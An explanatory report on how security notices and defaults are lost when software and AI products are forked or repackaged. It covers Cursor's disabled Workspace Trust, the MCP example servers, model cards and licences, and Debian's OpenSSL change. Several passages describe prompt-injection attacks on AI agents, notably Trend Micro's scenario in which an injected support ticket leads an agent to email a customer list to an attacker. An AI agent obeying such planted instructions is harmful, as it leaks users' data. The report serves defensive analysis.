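The audit was also advertising for 360, which sells security products, and it repeatedly praises the agent that found the flaws. On 24 June, five weeks after publication, 360's founder Zhou Hongyi presented the company's flaw-finding agent at a conference as part of a Chinese answer to Anthropic's Mythos model. *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (Beijing News 新京报, 2026) reports that the agent had found 3,432 flaws by then, of which regulators had confirmed 105. On the same day, 360 announced Nami Work, which it developed from its "lobster", according to *三六零推新一代AI工作平台“纳米Work”* (Securities Times 证券时报, 2026). 360 was therefore judging its competitors, and none of the ten products in the audit were its own.

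The flaws appear to be real despite 360's commercial interest. All 23 have numbers in China's national vulnerability database, and Trend Micro's researchers had found the canvas flaw independently. The interest matters more for 360's broader claims, such as that ordinary patching has "already failed", because 360 sells an alternative to patching and profits if readers believe those claims.

360 reported every flaw to the makers, but the audit quotes no replies and lists no fixed versions. Hiding the products' names in the case studies protects users while a flaw is unfixed, but it also leaves them with little information they can act on. A QClaw user can learn from the audit that 360 found one medium-rated "logic flaw" in the app, but not which versions have it or whether Tencent has fixed it.

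## Cursor and other AI code editors built from Visual Studio Code

Companies have been repackaging OpenClaw only since early 2026. Makers of AI code editors started earlier, so more is known about what happened to the protections they inherited. A code editor is a program developers use to read and write software. Microsoft publishes the code for its editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), under the MIT licence and updates it every month. Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity, Trae and Amazon's Kiro are all forks of that code.

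The makers of these products keep VS Code's layout and extension system and add an AI agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands in a terminal. Forking makes switching from VS Code easy because people can keep their settings and extensions, according to Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*. Cursor had more than a million daily users by the end of 2025, according to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*.

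### What Workspace Trust blocks

Developers often download other people's projects to read or try out. A project folder can contain instructions for the editor as well as code. One file might make the editor start a test server whenever someone opens the folder, and another might set which program checks the code for mistakes. In a malicious project, either file can make the editor run an attacker's program with the developer's permissions. Many developers keep the keys to their company's cloud systems on their laptops, so the attacker may get those too.

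Microsoft added Workspace Trust to VS Code in 2021 to prevent this. The goal, according to its roadmap, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine (2021), was to let people download and read a project "without any unauthorized code execution". When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, VS Code prompts them to say whether they trust the folder's authors. Microsoft (2021) explained that the user is asked because the editor can't detect whether code is malicious, but the user knows whether it came from a colleague or a stranger.

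A user who answers no can still read the files, but in *Restricted Mode*. This mode disables or limits automatic tasks, debugging, the terminal, many extensions and any project settings that could start a program. It also disables AI agents, because any file an agent reads could contain a prompt injection, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*. The same page warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode.

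### Cursor's default

Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reported on 10 September that Cursor came with Workspace Trust turned off. A project could therefore run a command as soon as someone opened its folder, whereas VS Code would have prompted the user and waited for an answer. Someone had already raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023, and Imperva published a working demonstration in September 2024 after asking Cursor's developers about it and getting no reply.

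Cursor's developers told Oasis that users could turn on Workspace Trust themselves and that new security guidance would follow. That guidance recommended opening untrusted projects in another tool, "such as a basic text editor". Cursor's *Agent Security* still gave this advice in September 2026, and Workspace Trust was still off by default. The feature is still in Cursor, but users have to find out that it exists and then add a line to a settings file to turn it on.

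The developers have given three reasons for this default. On Cursor's security page, they say people might confuse Restricted Mode with Privacy Mode, a Cursor setting that stops model providers from storing users' code. They also say the protection is subtle and hard to understand, since it guards against malicious folders but not malicious extensions. The third reason, given on the *Agent Security* page, is that "Restricted mode breaks AI features."

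The first reason is weak, because Cursor's developers could rename one of the two modes. The second describes a real gap, but Microsoft warns about the same gap, and Workspace Trust would still have stopped the attack that Oasis described. The third is the most serious, because people choose Cursor for its agent, and opening every folder in Restricted Mode would leave them with an ordinary editor. However, they would lose the agent only in folders they hadn't yet marked as trusted. Turning off the agent in a stranger's project also protects the user from prompt injection.

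### Interruptions, and other ways to ask

Trust prompts interrupt work. Cursor's separate command-line agent asks whether to trust a folder. *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)* is a complaint from a user who works in many folders and has to click through the prompt every time. The user suggests a setting to trust everything inside one parent folder.

Other coding tools already restrict projects that the user hasn't trusted. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes how Bob, the company's AI coding tool, asks for trust once per folder before loading any project settings. Users can trust a parent folder to avoid prompts for the projects inside it, and if they decline, Bob keeps working in a limited mode. Zed, a code editor that isn't a fork of VS Code, made its restricted mode the default in December 2025. Its developers acknowledge that this adds friction,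 and they also let users trust several projects at once.

Some makers have extended the trust prompt to AI features. Theia holds back the AI's tool calls until the user trusts the folder. CoCo Desktop, an AI editor described in Snowflake's documentation, shows a request to trust the folder in place of the chat window until the user agrees. These examples show that an AI editor can ask first and still be useful, though they don't prove that Cursor's users would accept the prompt. Some would doubtless click "yes" without thinking, as some OpenClaw users do.

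### What Cursor's approval steps cover

Cursor has its own confirmations. By default, its agent needs approval to run terminal commands, to connect to an outside tool and each time it uses that tool. It also needs approval to change configuration files, which closes another way to make the editor run something automatically. Amazon patched a flaw of this kind in Kiro in 2026, after researchers found that the agent could write a task that ran the next time someone opened the folder.

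These steps deal with a risk that VS Code didn't have in 2021, when it had no AI agent. They don't replace Workspace Trust, because in the attack Oasis described, the editor runs the command itself without involving the agent. Cursor also lets users approve some commands in advance or leave the decision to an automatic reviewer, options its developers describe as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". The agent can edit ordinary project files without asking. According to the documentation, if the project reloads automatically, those edits may run before the user has read them.

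Requiring approval for every command also has drawbacks. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user calls Cursor's command settings unsafe but also rejects constant approvals because they defeat the purpose of an agent. Workspace Trust is less tiring because it prompts once per folder rather than once per command.

Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*, a guide for organisations, recommended in November 2026 that administrators enforce Workspace Trust on employees' computers and use Restricted Mode only for "truly untrusted trees, not day-to-day repos". This restores the protection for people whose employer follows the guide, but a hobbyist who downloads an unfamiliar project at home is still not asked whether to trust it unless they have changed the setting.

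### "Shared responsibility" for malicious folders

Workspace Trust came up again in 2026, when the security company Mindgard described another way to attack Cursor through a folder. On Windows, Cursor looked in the opened folder for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and would run a malicious program with the same name. Mindgard's founder told The Hacker News that VS Code doesn't do this and that Cursor's developers added the behaviour after the fork.

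Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025 and published the details on 14 July 2026, when it was still unfixed. The next day, in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor's developers called the report out of scope for their bug bounty programme. They argued that customers share responsibility for security because they choose which projects to open, and pointed to Workspace Trust as the control for people who work with risky ones. They also admitted they had been too slow to answer the researcher.

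That argument would be stronger if the control were on by default, because customers can't reasonably share responsibility for a setting they have never heard of. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replied that the software itself should prevent a folder from running code when someone opens it. In August, Cursor's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.13.25, which no longer looks for Git in the opened folder.

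It is also unclear whether Workspace Trust would have helped, because Mindgard never tested it. According to The Hacker News, the security firm Cymulate found that a similar flaw in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool let a planted program run before the trust prompt appeared.

*Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the same weakness in another feature of Cursor's command-line agent. When a user started the agent with an option meant to keep it away from their main working copy, it ran a setup command from the project before asking whether the user trusted the project. The prompt therefore came too late to protect the user from that command, which ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched the sandbox on.

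Cursor's developers moved this command behind the prompt within three days of the report. They then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so users who hadn't updated got no notice that their version was unsafe. The researchers said in August that the sandbox problem remained. Cursor's developers had published 33 advisories for other flaws by mid-July. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a staff member answering a complaint about the Git flaw agreed that the company should communicate better.

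### Old Chromium in Cursor and Windsurf

VS Code is built with Electron, a framework for making desktop programs with web technology. Electron contains Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, and VS Code uses Chromium's engine to display its windows. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through Electron, and usually VS Code, before it reaches a fork. OpenClaw-based products have the same kind of patch lag, but with fewer steps.

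OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* reported in October 2025 that Cursor and Windsurf contained a Chromium version with at least 94 known flaws, counting those published since Cursor's last Chromium update on 21 March. In an earlier analysis, OX Security had counted 80 by looking up the version in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of flaws. Both editors were then six major Chromium releases behind, while VS Code was keeping its copy up to date.

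OX tested one of the 94 flaws. The flaw crashed the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf but didn't work on the current VS Code, which is good evidence that the old Chromium caused the crashes. OX argued that an attacker could use the same flaw to run code, but it demonstrated only the crash. It had conceded in the earlier analysis that a browser flaw might not apply directly to a desktop program.

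The figure of 94 is a count of known flaws in one component, and nobody has shown that an attacker could use all of them against Cursor. The count still matters because attackers had already exploited five of the flaws in OX's earlier list. Users also couldn't protect themselves by changing a setting, as they could with Workspace Trust.

#### The makers' replies, and the update

Cursor's developers first replied that a crash users cause themselves was out of scope. Windsurf's makers didn't reply. After press coverage, Cursor's security team posted a fuller statement in the forum thread *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The team acknowledged that Cursor used an old version of Chromium and promised fixes by the end of October. They said they had found no way to exploit the flaws without user action, and that Cursor asks for confirmation before the risky steps. This makes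 an attack harder, but a developer may well click a link that looks like documentation.

Version details posted by users in *How does Cursor track with Visual Studio Code releases?* give some idea of the delay. A copy of Cursor from 15 June has Chromium 132.0.6834.210, and a copy from 20 October has the same build, although Cursor had moved from VS Code 1.96 to 1.99 in between. A newer VS Code version in Cursor therefore doesn't always come with a newer Chromium.

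Cursor then updated. A user in the forum thread about the 94 flaws later found that Cursor was using Chromium 138, the first major version with a fix for the flaw OX had tested. Windsurf's October release notes also listed a newer version, according to Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025).

By spring 2026 Cursor was behind again. *Can Cursor 2.7 update to VS Code v1.110?* reports that it was based on VS Code 1.105, five releases back. According to Cursor's security page, the developers merge Microsoft's changes about every two releases, so they were well behind their own schedule. They also say they copy fixes for severe flaws without waiting for the next merge. If they did so here, Cursor was safer than its old version number suggests.

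Cursor's "About" window shows which VS Code version it is based on, and the security page directs users to Microsoft's advisories. Users have to work out for themselves which of the listed flaws Cursor's developers have already fixed. In *Define clear policy on VS Code base updates*, users ask for a published policy and complain about missing security updates.

### Extensions from another registry

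Microsoft's licence for its extension marketplace bars other companies' products from using it, so these editors use Open VSX, a public registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* (Loungou, 2025) disclosed a flaw in the registry that could have allowed unauthorised uploads. The foundation found no evidence of misuse but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution.

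Cursor's users also lost a security check because of the change of registry. VS Code verifies a digital signature on each extension it downloads, to make sure nobody has altered the file. According to Cursor's security page, this check is off by default, and users who turn it on will see an error at every download. Cursor's developers said they planned to support the check later. In their November 2026 guide, they offer signature verification as an option for organisations.

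#### Recommended extensions that didn't exist

VS Code recommends extensions that might be useful. For instance, it suggests a PostgreSQL extension to someone who has that database program installed. The forks inherited Microsoft's list of recommendations. The security company Koi found that some of the listed extensions didn't exist on Open VSX and that nobody had claimed their publishers' names there. An attacker could have registered such a name and uploaded malware under it, which the editor could then have recommended.

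Koi claimed several of the names itself and uploaded placeholders that did nothing. By Koi's count, more than 1,000 developers installed them, even though the descriptions called them placeholders. The problem, which The Hacker News covered in January 2026, affected Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity and Trae.

Koi reported the problem to Cursor's developers on 24 November 2025, and they had fixed it by 1 December. Google closed Koi's report twice before accepting it, removed 13 extensions on 26 December and marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026. Windsurf's makers never answered. The Eclipse Foundation worked with Koi to secure the remaining names, which protected users of all the editors, including Windsurf.

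The danger arose because the forks kept Microsoft's list of recommendations after losing access to Microsoft's marketplace, and the recommendations were safe only with that marketplace. A distributor that replaces one part of a product also has to check the defaults that relied on that part.

#### A warning that stays on the registry's website

Many other extension names were still free on Open VSX after the recommended ones were secured. In July 2026, Pluto Security examined what happens when someone moves from VS Code to a fork and imports their extensions. The editor downloads whatever Open VSX has under the same names rather than copying the files already on the computer, so the extensions may come from a different author.

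Open VSX warns about this on its website. If an uploader isn't a verified owner of the publisher's name, the extension's page displays a notice with the uploader's actual account. Pluto tested whether the notice reached people inside the editors:

| Editor | Importing from VS Code | Installing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No warning | Asks about trust, but shows only the claimed name |
| Windsurf and Devin | No warning | Asks about trust, but shows only the claimed name |
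| Kiro | Asks about trust, but shows only the claimed name | Asks about trust, but shows only the claimed name |

The registry's warning is now on a page that most users have no reason to visit. The prompts that do appear are little help, because the claimed name is the one users know from VS Code, and a user who trusted the original author will naturally answer yes.

Pluto found 150 popular extensions that throwaway accounts had republished under their original names. None contained malicious code at the time, but many had been changed to run whenever the editor starts. Extensions update automatically by default, so the accounts' owners could have added malware later without users' approval. The original extensions had over 46 million installations in VS Code, but that figure doesn't measure how many people installed the copies. Pluto also found that some of these accounts had inflated their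 Open VSX download counts past a million, so those counts are unreliable too.

Open VSX removed the 150 copies. When Pluto published, it was still waiting for the editors' makers to respond. Cursor's November guide offers organisations a waiting period, so employees' computers install a new version of an extension only after it has been public for a set number of hours. The delay gives researchers time to spot a malicious update, but it doesn't help users identify who uploaded the extension.

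## Notices lost when reference code and AI models are copied

Open VSX's warning about unverified uploaders reaches few people because it is on a website and not in the extension. Notices about example code and AI models have the same weakness. They are usually in a README file or a *model card* (a document that describes an AI model), separate from the code or model itself. A program runs without its README, and an app can load a model without showing its card, so the notice is lost when a programmer copies only the code or the model.

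### Example servers for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) reports that by June 2026, GitHub had 33,319 projects involving MCP with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. An MCP *server* is a small program that offers a model one set of tools, for example to read a database or search a folder.

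Anthropic also published a collection of example servers. In its README, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and ask developers to add safeguards that suit their own use. This is a statement of intended use, like OpenClaw's rule of one trusted operator per gateway.

The wording seems to have been weaker at first. Glama's *Slack MCP Server*, a page in a catalogue of MCP servers, preserves an early README that opens by calling the servers "reference implementations" but doesn't warn there about production use. People who forked the collection early may never have received the stronger warning.

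### The SQLite server: an unfixed flaw and 5,000 forks

One of the examples is a server that lets a model read and change records in SQLite, a small and very common database program. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a SQL injection flaw in the server, a kind of flaw programmers learned to prevent long ago. The server inserted outside text directly into database commands, so text it should only have stored could act as a command.

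Trend Micro gives the example of a company whose AI agent handles customers' support tickets. The company checks new tickets for prompt injections before the agent sees them. An attacker sends a ticket that uses the flaw, an old kind of database vulnerability, to create a second ticket with hidden instructions in it. The second ticket is already marked as open, so it bypasses the check. The agent finds it among the company's own records, follows the instructions and emails a customer list to the attacker.

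Anthropic had archived the server on 29 May 2025, leaving the code online but no longer maintaining it. Trend Micro reported the flaw privately on 11 June. Anthropic planned no patch and replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration.

By then, people had forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times, according to Trend Micro. That number almost certainly covers the whole collection of servers, because GitHub counts forks by repository and the SQLite server was only one folder. Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol Servers* recorded 660 forks of the collection in December 2024. Programmers also fork a project just to suggest a small change to it, but the count misses everyone who copied the folder by hand or installed the finished package. Trend Micro thinks many of the copies were "likely in production" but names no product that contained one.

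Anthropic never repaired its own version, but at least one copy has been repaired. In a post on Cursor's forum, *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a developer presents a fork that no longer has the flaw and includes tests for 11 kinds of injection. The only evidence for the repair is the developer's own testing.

### The Postgres server: stronger evidence of use

Another server from the same collection connects a model to PostgreSQL (Postgres), a database program that many companies use. It was supposed to let the model read data but not change it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw that let a request escape the read-only mode and delete everything in the database.

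| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw in it |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of that report, reports it again and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | The engineer sends the patch to Zed Industries, which releases a fixed version of its own fork the same day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the code on GitHub and archives the server |
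| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic marks the server as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using it |

Zed Industries makes the Zed code editor, so its fork is the clearest evidence that a software company was distributing a copy of one of the examples. The fork had the fix seven weeks before Anthropic did.

Anthropic's fix never reached the packages that people install. The npm package still had the flaw in August 2025, when it was downloaded about 21,000 times a week. Pauly reports in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* that monthly downloads rose from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 about five months later. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* gives a roughly consistent but undated figure of 63,270 a week. Download counts don't show how many people use the server, and Pauly attributes many downloads to demonstrations and automated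 tests. He believes that a growing number of teams also run the server on real data, but he sells a competing product and gives no count of those teams.

#### Where the warning went

Pauly argues that the warning is in the wrong place, because the installation command works and only people who visit the archive on GitHub see the warning. He is mostly right, since the maintainers put it in the README for the whole collection, while the npm package came with the Postgres server's own README. In the package description that Socket reproduces, a new user finds a promise of "read-only access", which the flaw breaks, but no warning or mention that the server is only an example.

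Pauly also writes that nothing on the npm page shows that the server is archived. However, Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* lists the npm package as deprecated, so npm's records do contain a signal, though someone whose AI app installs the server in the background may not see it. On PyPI, the main site for Python packages, the page *SQLite MCP Server* has a banner saying that the project is archived and will probably get no new releases. The page doesn't mention the flaw or say that the server is an example.

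Other websites varied in whether they kept the notice. Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces the archive's README, including the line "NO SECURITY GUARANTEES ARE PROVIDED FOR THESE ARCHIVED SERVERS." *MCP Servers*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, describes the same collection as offering "production-ready integrations", although its maintainers say the opposite.

The maintainers' own pages are also inconsistent. The archive's README directs people who need servers for production use to the maintained collection, but that collection's README warns that its servers aren't meant for production either. The same README includes a sample configuration that installs the Postgres and GitHub servers, although it lists both as archived. Beginners tend to copy samples, and anyone who copies this one gets the unfixed Postgres package.

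#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's reply to Trend Micro is reasonable when applied to developers who studied an example and wrote their own server. No project can maintain every demonstration, and archiving one openly is better than neglecting it. The reply is less convincing for people who installed the server from npm or PyPI, because Anthropic had published it there as a finished package under an official name. In the Postgres case, the fix was already in the code on GitHub, and one last release would have protected every new installation.

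Reference code can still receive security fixes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in the Git server, which is still part of the maintained collection. One let an attacker run commands through the text that the model passes to the tool, and the other let the server reach folders outside the one the user had chosen. Version 2025.12.17 fixed both. But the maintainers state in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* that the repository is not eligible for vulnerability reports because it contains only reference implementations. If researchers don't report flaws because of this policy, owners of copies will hear about fewer of them.

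It is hard to tell how much the examples spread bad habits as well as bad code. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a later search of more than 19,000 MCP repositories, found that three types of flaw, including SQL injection, made up most of the exploitable ones. Some of the programmers who left their code open to SQL injection may have learned from Anthropic's SQLite server, but people were making this mistake long before MCP existed.

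### What a model card records

People share an AI model as files of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to calculate its answers. The weights contain no readable description of what the model is for. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that description is in the model card, a README file stored next to the weights, as *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains.

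A model card can describe a model's intended uses, performance, compatibility, risks and effects on people. For example, the card for a model that summarises medical notes might state that its developers trained it on notes about adult patients in English-speaking hospitals, that it often gets drug doses wrong, and that nobody should use it to choose a treatment. An app maker can download the weights and build them into a product for a children's clinic in Spain without ever opening the card, and the product would still produce summaries.

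Many models on Hugging Face are made from other models. A developer may *fine-tune* a model by training it further on new material, or *quantise* it by compressing it to run on a smaller computer. Each result is a new model with its own page and card, and others can build on it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 146 such descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations.

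About a third of all the models had no model card. When a derived model and its parent both had cards, the derived model's card was on average about 5,000 characters (roughly 600 words) shorter, or about half the length of the parent's. Around 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Software can fill in the training settings on a card, but a person has to consider what the new model might get wrong.

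These figures show that documentation gets thinner, but not how many warnings disappeared, because Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length and did not check which passages were missing. A short card may leave out a long table of test scores and keep every warning, or it may link to the parent's card. A few well-documented models with thousands of descendants can also change the average a lot. Copying the whole card isn't always right, because fine-tuning changes how a model behaves and may make some of the old statements false.

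Developers can also label a model's Hugging Face page with the name of its parent model. Readers who find little on the model's card can then follow the label to the parent's fuller card and read the warning there. People who use an app built on the model see neither the card nor the label.

### Licences that change from parent to derived model

Many AI models come with licences that restrict what people may do with them. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models and found different licences in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. Most of the changes were from licences with restrictions towards more permissive ones. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order. The share that removed a restriction must be smaller, because some steps in the ranking, such as from the MIT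 licence to the similar Apache licence, make little difference.

The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses, including making sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a model derived from it to include a copy of the licence. When developers of derived models replaced this licence, they most often chose the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which forbids those uses. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than about the small risk that someone will enforce the original terms.

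### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences one step further, into software that uses the models. They took 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned them, and kept only projects whose code loaded a model. They compared each model's licence with the licences they found in the project. The licences conflicted in 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5%).

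| Model's licence | Project's licence | Links | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI licence with use restrictions | Permissive | 109,214 | 84.9% |
| Non-commercial | Permissive | 8,980 | 7.0% |
| Non-commercial, same terms for adaptations | Permissive | 3,338 | 2.6% |
| Permissive | Public domain | 2,117 | 1.6% |
| Copyleft (adaptations must stay open) | Permissive | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| All other combinations | | 3,217 | 2.5% |

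Projects that used a model with an AI licence almost never adopted a licence of the same type (0.4% of links). The researchers calculated that developers could resolve 86.4% of all the licence conflicts by choosing another licence for their project, which suggests that most developers had not read the model's terms or had misunderstood them.

However, the figure of 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the AI licences. A European Union compatibility table designed for ordinary software finds conflicts in only 3.2% of the same links. Most of the difference comes from a rule Jewitt and colleagues added, which requires an application to include the model's original terms even if the developer's own code has a different licence. The rule is reasonable because they found this requirement in many AI licences.

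Some of these projects may not have broken it. Code that loads a model often contains only the model's name, and the user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face. In that case the developer has not distributed the model, and the project's MIT licence may cover only the developer's own work. The study is therefore better evidence of how often a project's licence does not indicate the model's restrictions than of how often developers broke the law. Either way, users who check the project's licence find permission to do almost anything.

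### Use restrictions that distributors must pass on

The best-known licences of this type are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. They let people use, change and sell a model for any purpose that isn't on a list of forbidden ones. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice or to spread false information in order to harm others. Anyone who distributes the model or a version of it has to give recipients a copy of the licence and include the same restrictions in their own terms as an enforceable condition. Recipients who pass the model on have the same duty.

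Unlike the MIT licence, a RAIL licence therefore makes a distributor responsible for passing on limits on use to the next person. This duty covers only what the licence contains, so a developer could comply fully and still discard the model card, including its information about errors and bias.

Losing such a clause has different consequences from losing a warning. Removing OpenClaw's security notice breaks no rule, but it leaves users facing the same danger without knowing about it. Someone who removes a RAIL clause breaks the licence and may lose the right to use the model. The restriction still applies, since a distributor generally can't grant rights it never had. A company that downloads a derived model with an MIT licence may therefore be breaking terms it has never seen.

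The two also protect different people, since a warning helps users avoid harm to themselves, while most RAIL clauses protect other people from the user. A clause won't stop a scammer from producing fake news, even if the distributor keeps it. But it gives the model's developers grounds to act against the scammer, and honest companies that read it learn of a limit they might not have considered. Some clauses also serve as warnings. The ban on medical advice suggests that the model isn't reliable enough to give it, and the makers of a health app would miss that if the clause were removed.

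### Small models called "DeepSeek-R1"

A model's name can also contain a caveat. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Even in compressed form, it needs more than 400 GB of memory, far more than a home computer has. DeepSeek also released six small models, which it made by training other companies' existing models on R1's answers, a method called *distillation*. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama models, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time.

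DeepSeek's full names for these models, such as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B", made their origin clear. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shortened this name to `deepseek-r1:8b`, leaving out "Distill" and "Llama". In *How to run DeepSeek R1 locally*, a discussion among programmers, one complained that such names were confusing a lot of people. Another described the small versions as very low-quality Qwen and Llama models that nobody could use to judge the real R1.

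Users could underrate R1 or overrate their own copy of it. Someone who tried the 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop and got poor answers might conclude that the praise for R1 was exaggerated. Someone else might read that R1 matched the best American models, assume that their private copy was as good, and trust it with work it couldn't do. The mistake can also affect security, because someone who picked "DeepSeek-R1" to follow OpenClaw's advice about strong models might get a small Llama model instead.

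The name also hid a question about the licence. DeepSeek had attached the MIT licence to the Llama-based models, and Willison wasn't sure this was compatible with Meta's terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built from it to begin the model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek put its own name first, and Ollama's short label then dropped "Llama".

After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, Ollama put the new versions under the same name. Willison found that the same command fetched the Llama-based model one week and a different model, built from Qwen 3, the next. A company that had tested `deepseek-r1:8b` and then installed it on more computers could have ended up running a model it had never tested.

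## Linux packages and container images that changed warnings and defaults

Ollama changed what a model's name referred to but didn't change the models. Linux packagers often edit the program too. Debian's volunteers have done this for decades and argue about it on public mailing lists, so readers can often find out why they removed something and what the original authors thought.

### A Valgrind warning in Debian's OpenSSL

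OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for encryption. On 19 April 2006, Richard Kettlewell reported to Debian that its random number generator triggered warnings in Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. OpenSSL was reading memory before anything had been written to it. This is usually a mistake, but OpenSSL's developers allowed it on purpose, hoping the leftover data would add a little randomness. The warnings also appeared when people checked other programs that used OpenSSL, which made real errors harder to find.

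Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the Debian package, traced the warnings to two identical lines of code. On 1 May he asked the openssl-dev mailing list about removing both, and said he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator. Ulf Möller, writing from an OpenSSL address, answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another reply pointed out that OpenSSL already had a build option, PURIFY, that silenced the warnings.

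Roeckx disabled both lines. Debian's *marked as done (valgrind-clean the RNG)* (2006) records the bug as fixed in version 0.9.8b-1 on 14 May. But Debian's security advisory, Weimer's *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008), lists 0.9.8c-1, uploaded on 17 September, as the first vulnerable version.

### About 32,768 possible keys

An encryption key is safe only if nobody can guess it, so a program needs unpredictable data to make one. OpenSSL collects this data, much of it from the operating system, in a pool that it uses to produce random numbers. Hudson (2008) explained in *The actual change*, the day after the advisory, that only one of the two lines was essential to this.

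| | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| When it ran | When a program added data to the pool | When a program asked for random numbers |
| What it mixed in | The data the program supplied | Whatever was in the memory about to receive the numbers |
| Upstream's note in the code | None | "purify complains", with an option to leave the line out |
| Effect of removing it | The pool ignores nearly all unpredictable data | Very little |

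According to *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009), without the first line, OpenSSL still mixed in the number of bytes a program supplied but not the bytes themselves. An attacker could work out that number by studying the program. Only the process ID, the number Linux gives each running program, still varied from one run to the next. OpenSSL's developers had included it to stop two copies of one program from producing the same random numbers.

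Process IDs on these systems went up to 32,767. The standard tool for making SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers, could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size (Cox, 2008, *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*). If the tool ran as process 4,211 on two similar computers, it made the same key on both.

The keys also depended on how the processor stores numbers in memory, so different kinds of computer had different sets of keys. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives a total of 294,912 keys for each key size, nine times 32,768. Yilek and colleagues estimated that an attacker could generate all the possible web server keys in hours or days, then look for servers that used one of them.

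OpenSSL estimates how much unpredictable data is in its randomness pool and returns an error if there is too little. Debian's change made this safeguard useless because the library kept raising the estimate while ignoring the data, so programs saw no error.

Ordinary tests wouldn't have found the fault either, because the numbers from any single run looked random and the problem showed only when someone compared several runs. Cox thinks people would have noticed much sooner if every run had produced the same key. According to a reader's comment on Cox's article, Luciano Bello, who discovered the flaw in 2008, had needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

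### What OpenSSL's developers had not written down

According to *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008), OpenSSL's developers evidently knew that the generator might read uninitialized memory, but they had not documented this in the code. No comment explained that the first line supplied nearly all the randomness. The only hint was the note on the second line, which was misleading because anyone who saw that one line was optional could easily assume the other was too.

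OpenSSL's *Frequently Asked Questions* eventually explained the Valgrind warnings and the build options that prevent them. The explanation mentions version 0.9.8f, so it came after Debian's change. A reader of Edge's article says older documentation already described the PURIFY option. If so, Roeckx could have found a safe solution there, and in any case someone had told him about it in the second reply on the mailing list. Cox adds that the original bug report contained a correct fix, which Roeckx rejected because he had seen similar warnings elsewhere.

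Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team blamed Debian in *The perils of security tools*. He argues that distributors should send their changes upstream instead of patching their own copies, and should "never fix a bug you don't understand". He says that if Debian had submitted this change, his team would have laughed and then explained why it was a terrible idea.

Laurie is probably right about that, because people review a proposed patch more closely than a question about two lines. Roeckx didn't show the surrounding code or make it clear that he would ship the change to all Debian users. Möller may have thought he was approving a temporary change for debugging.

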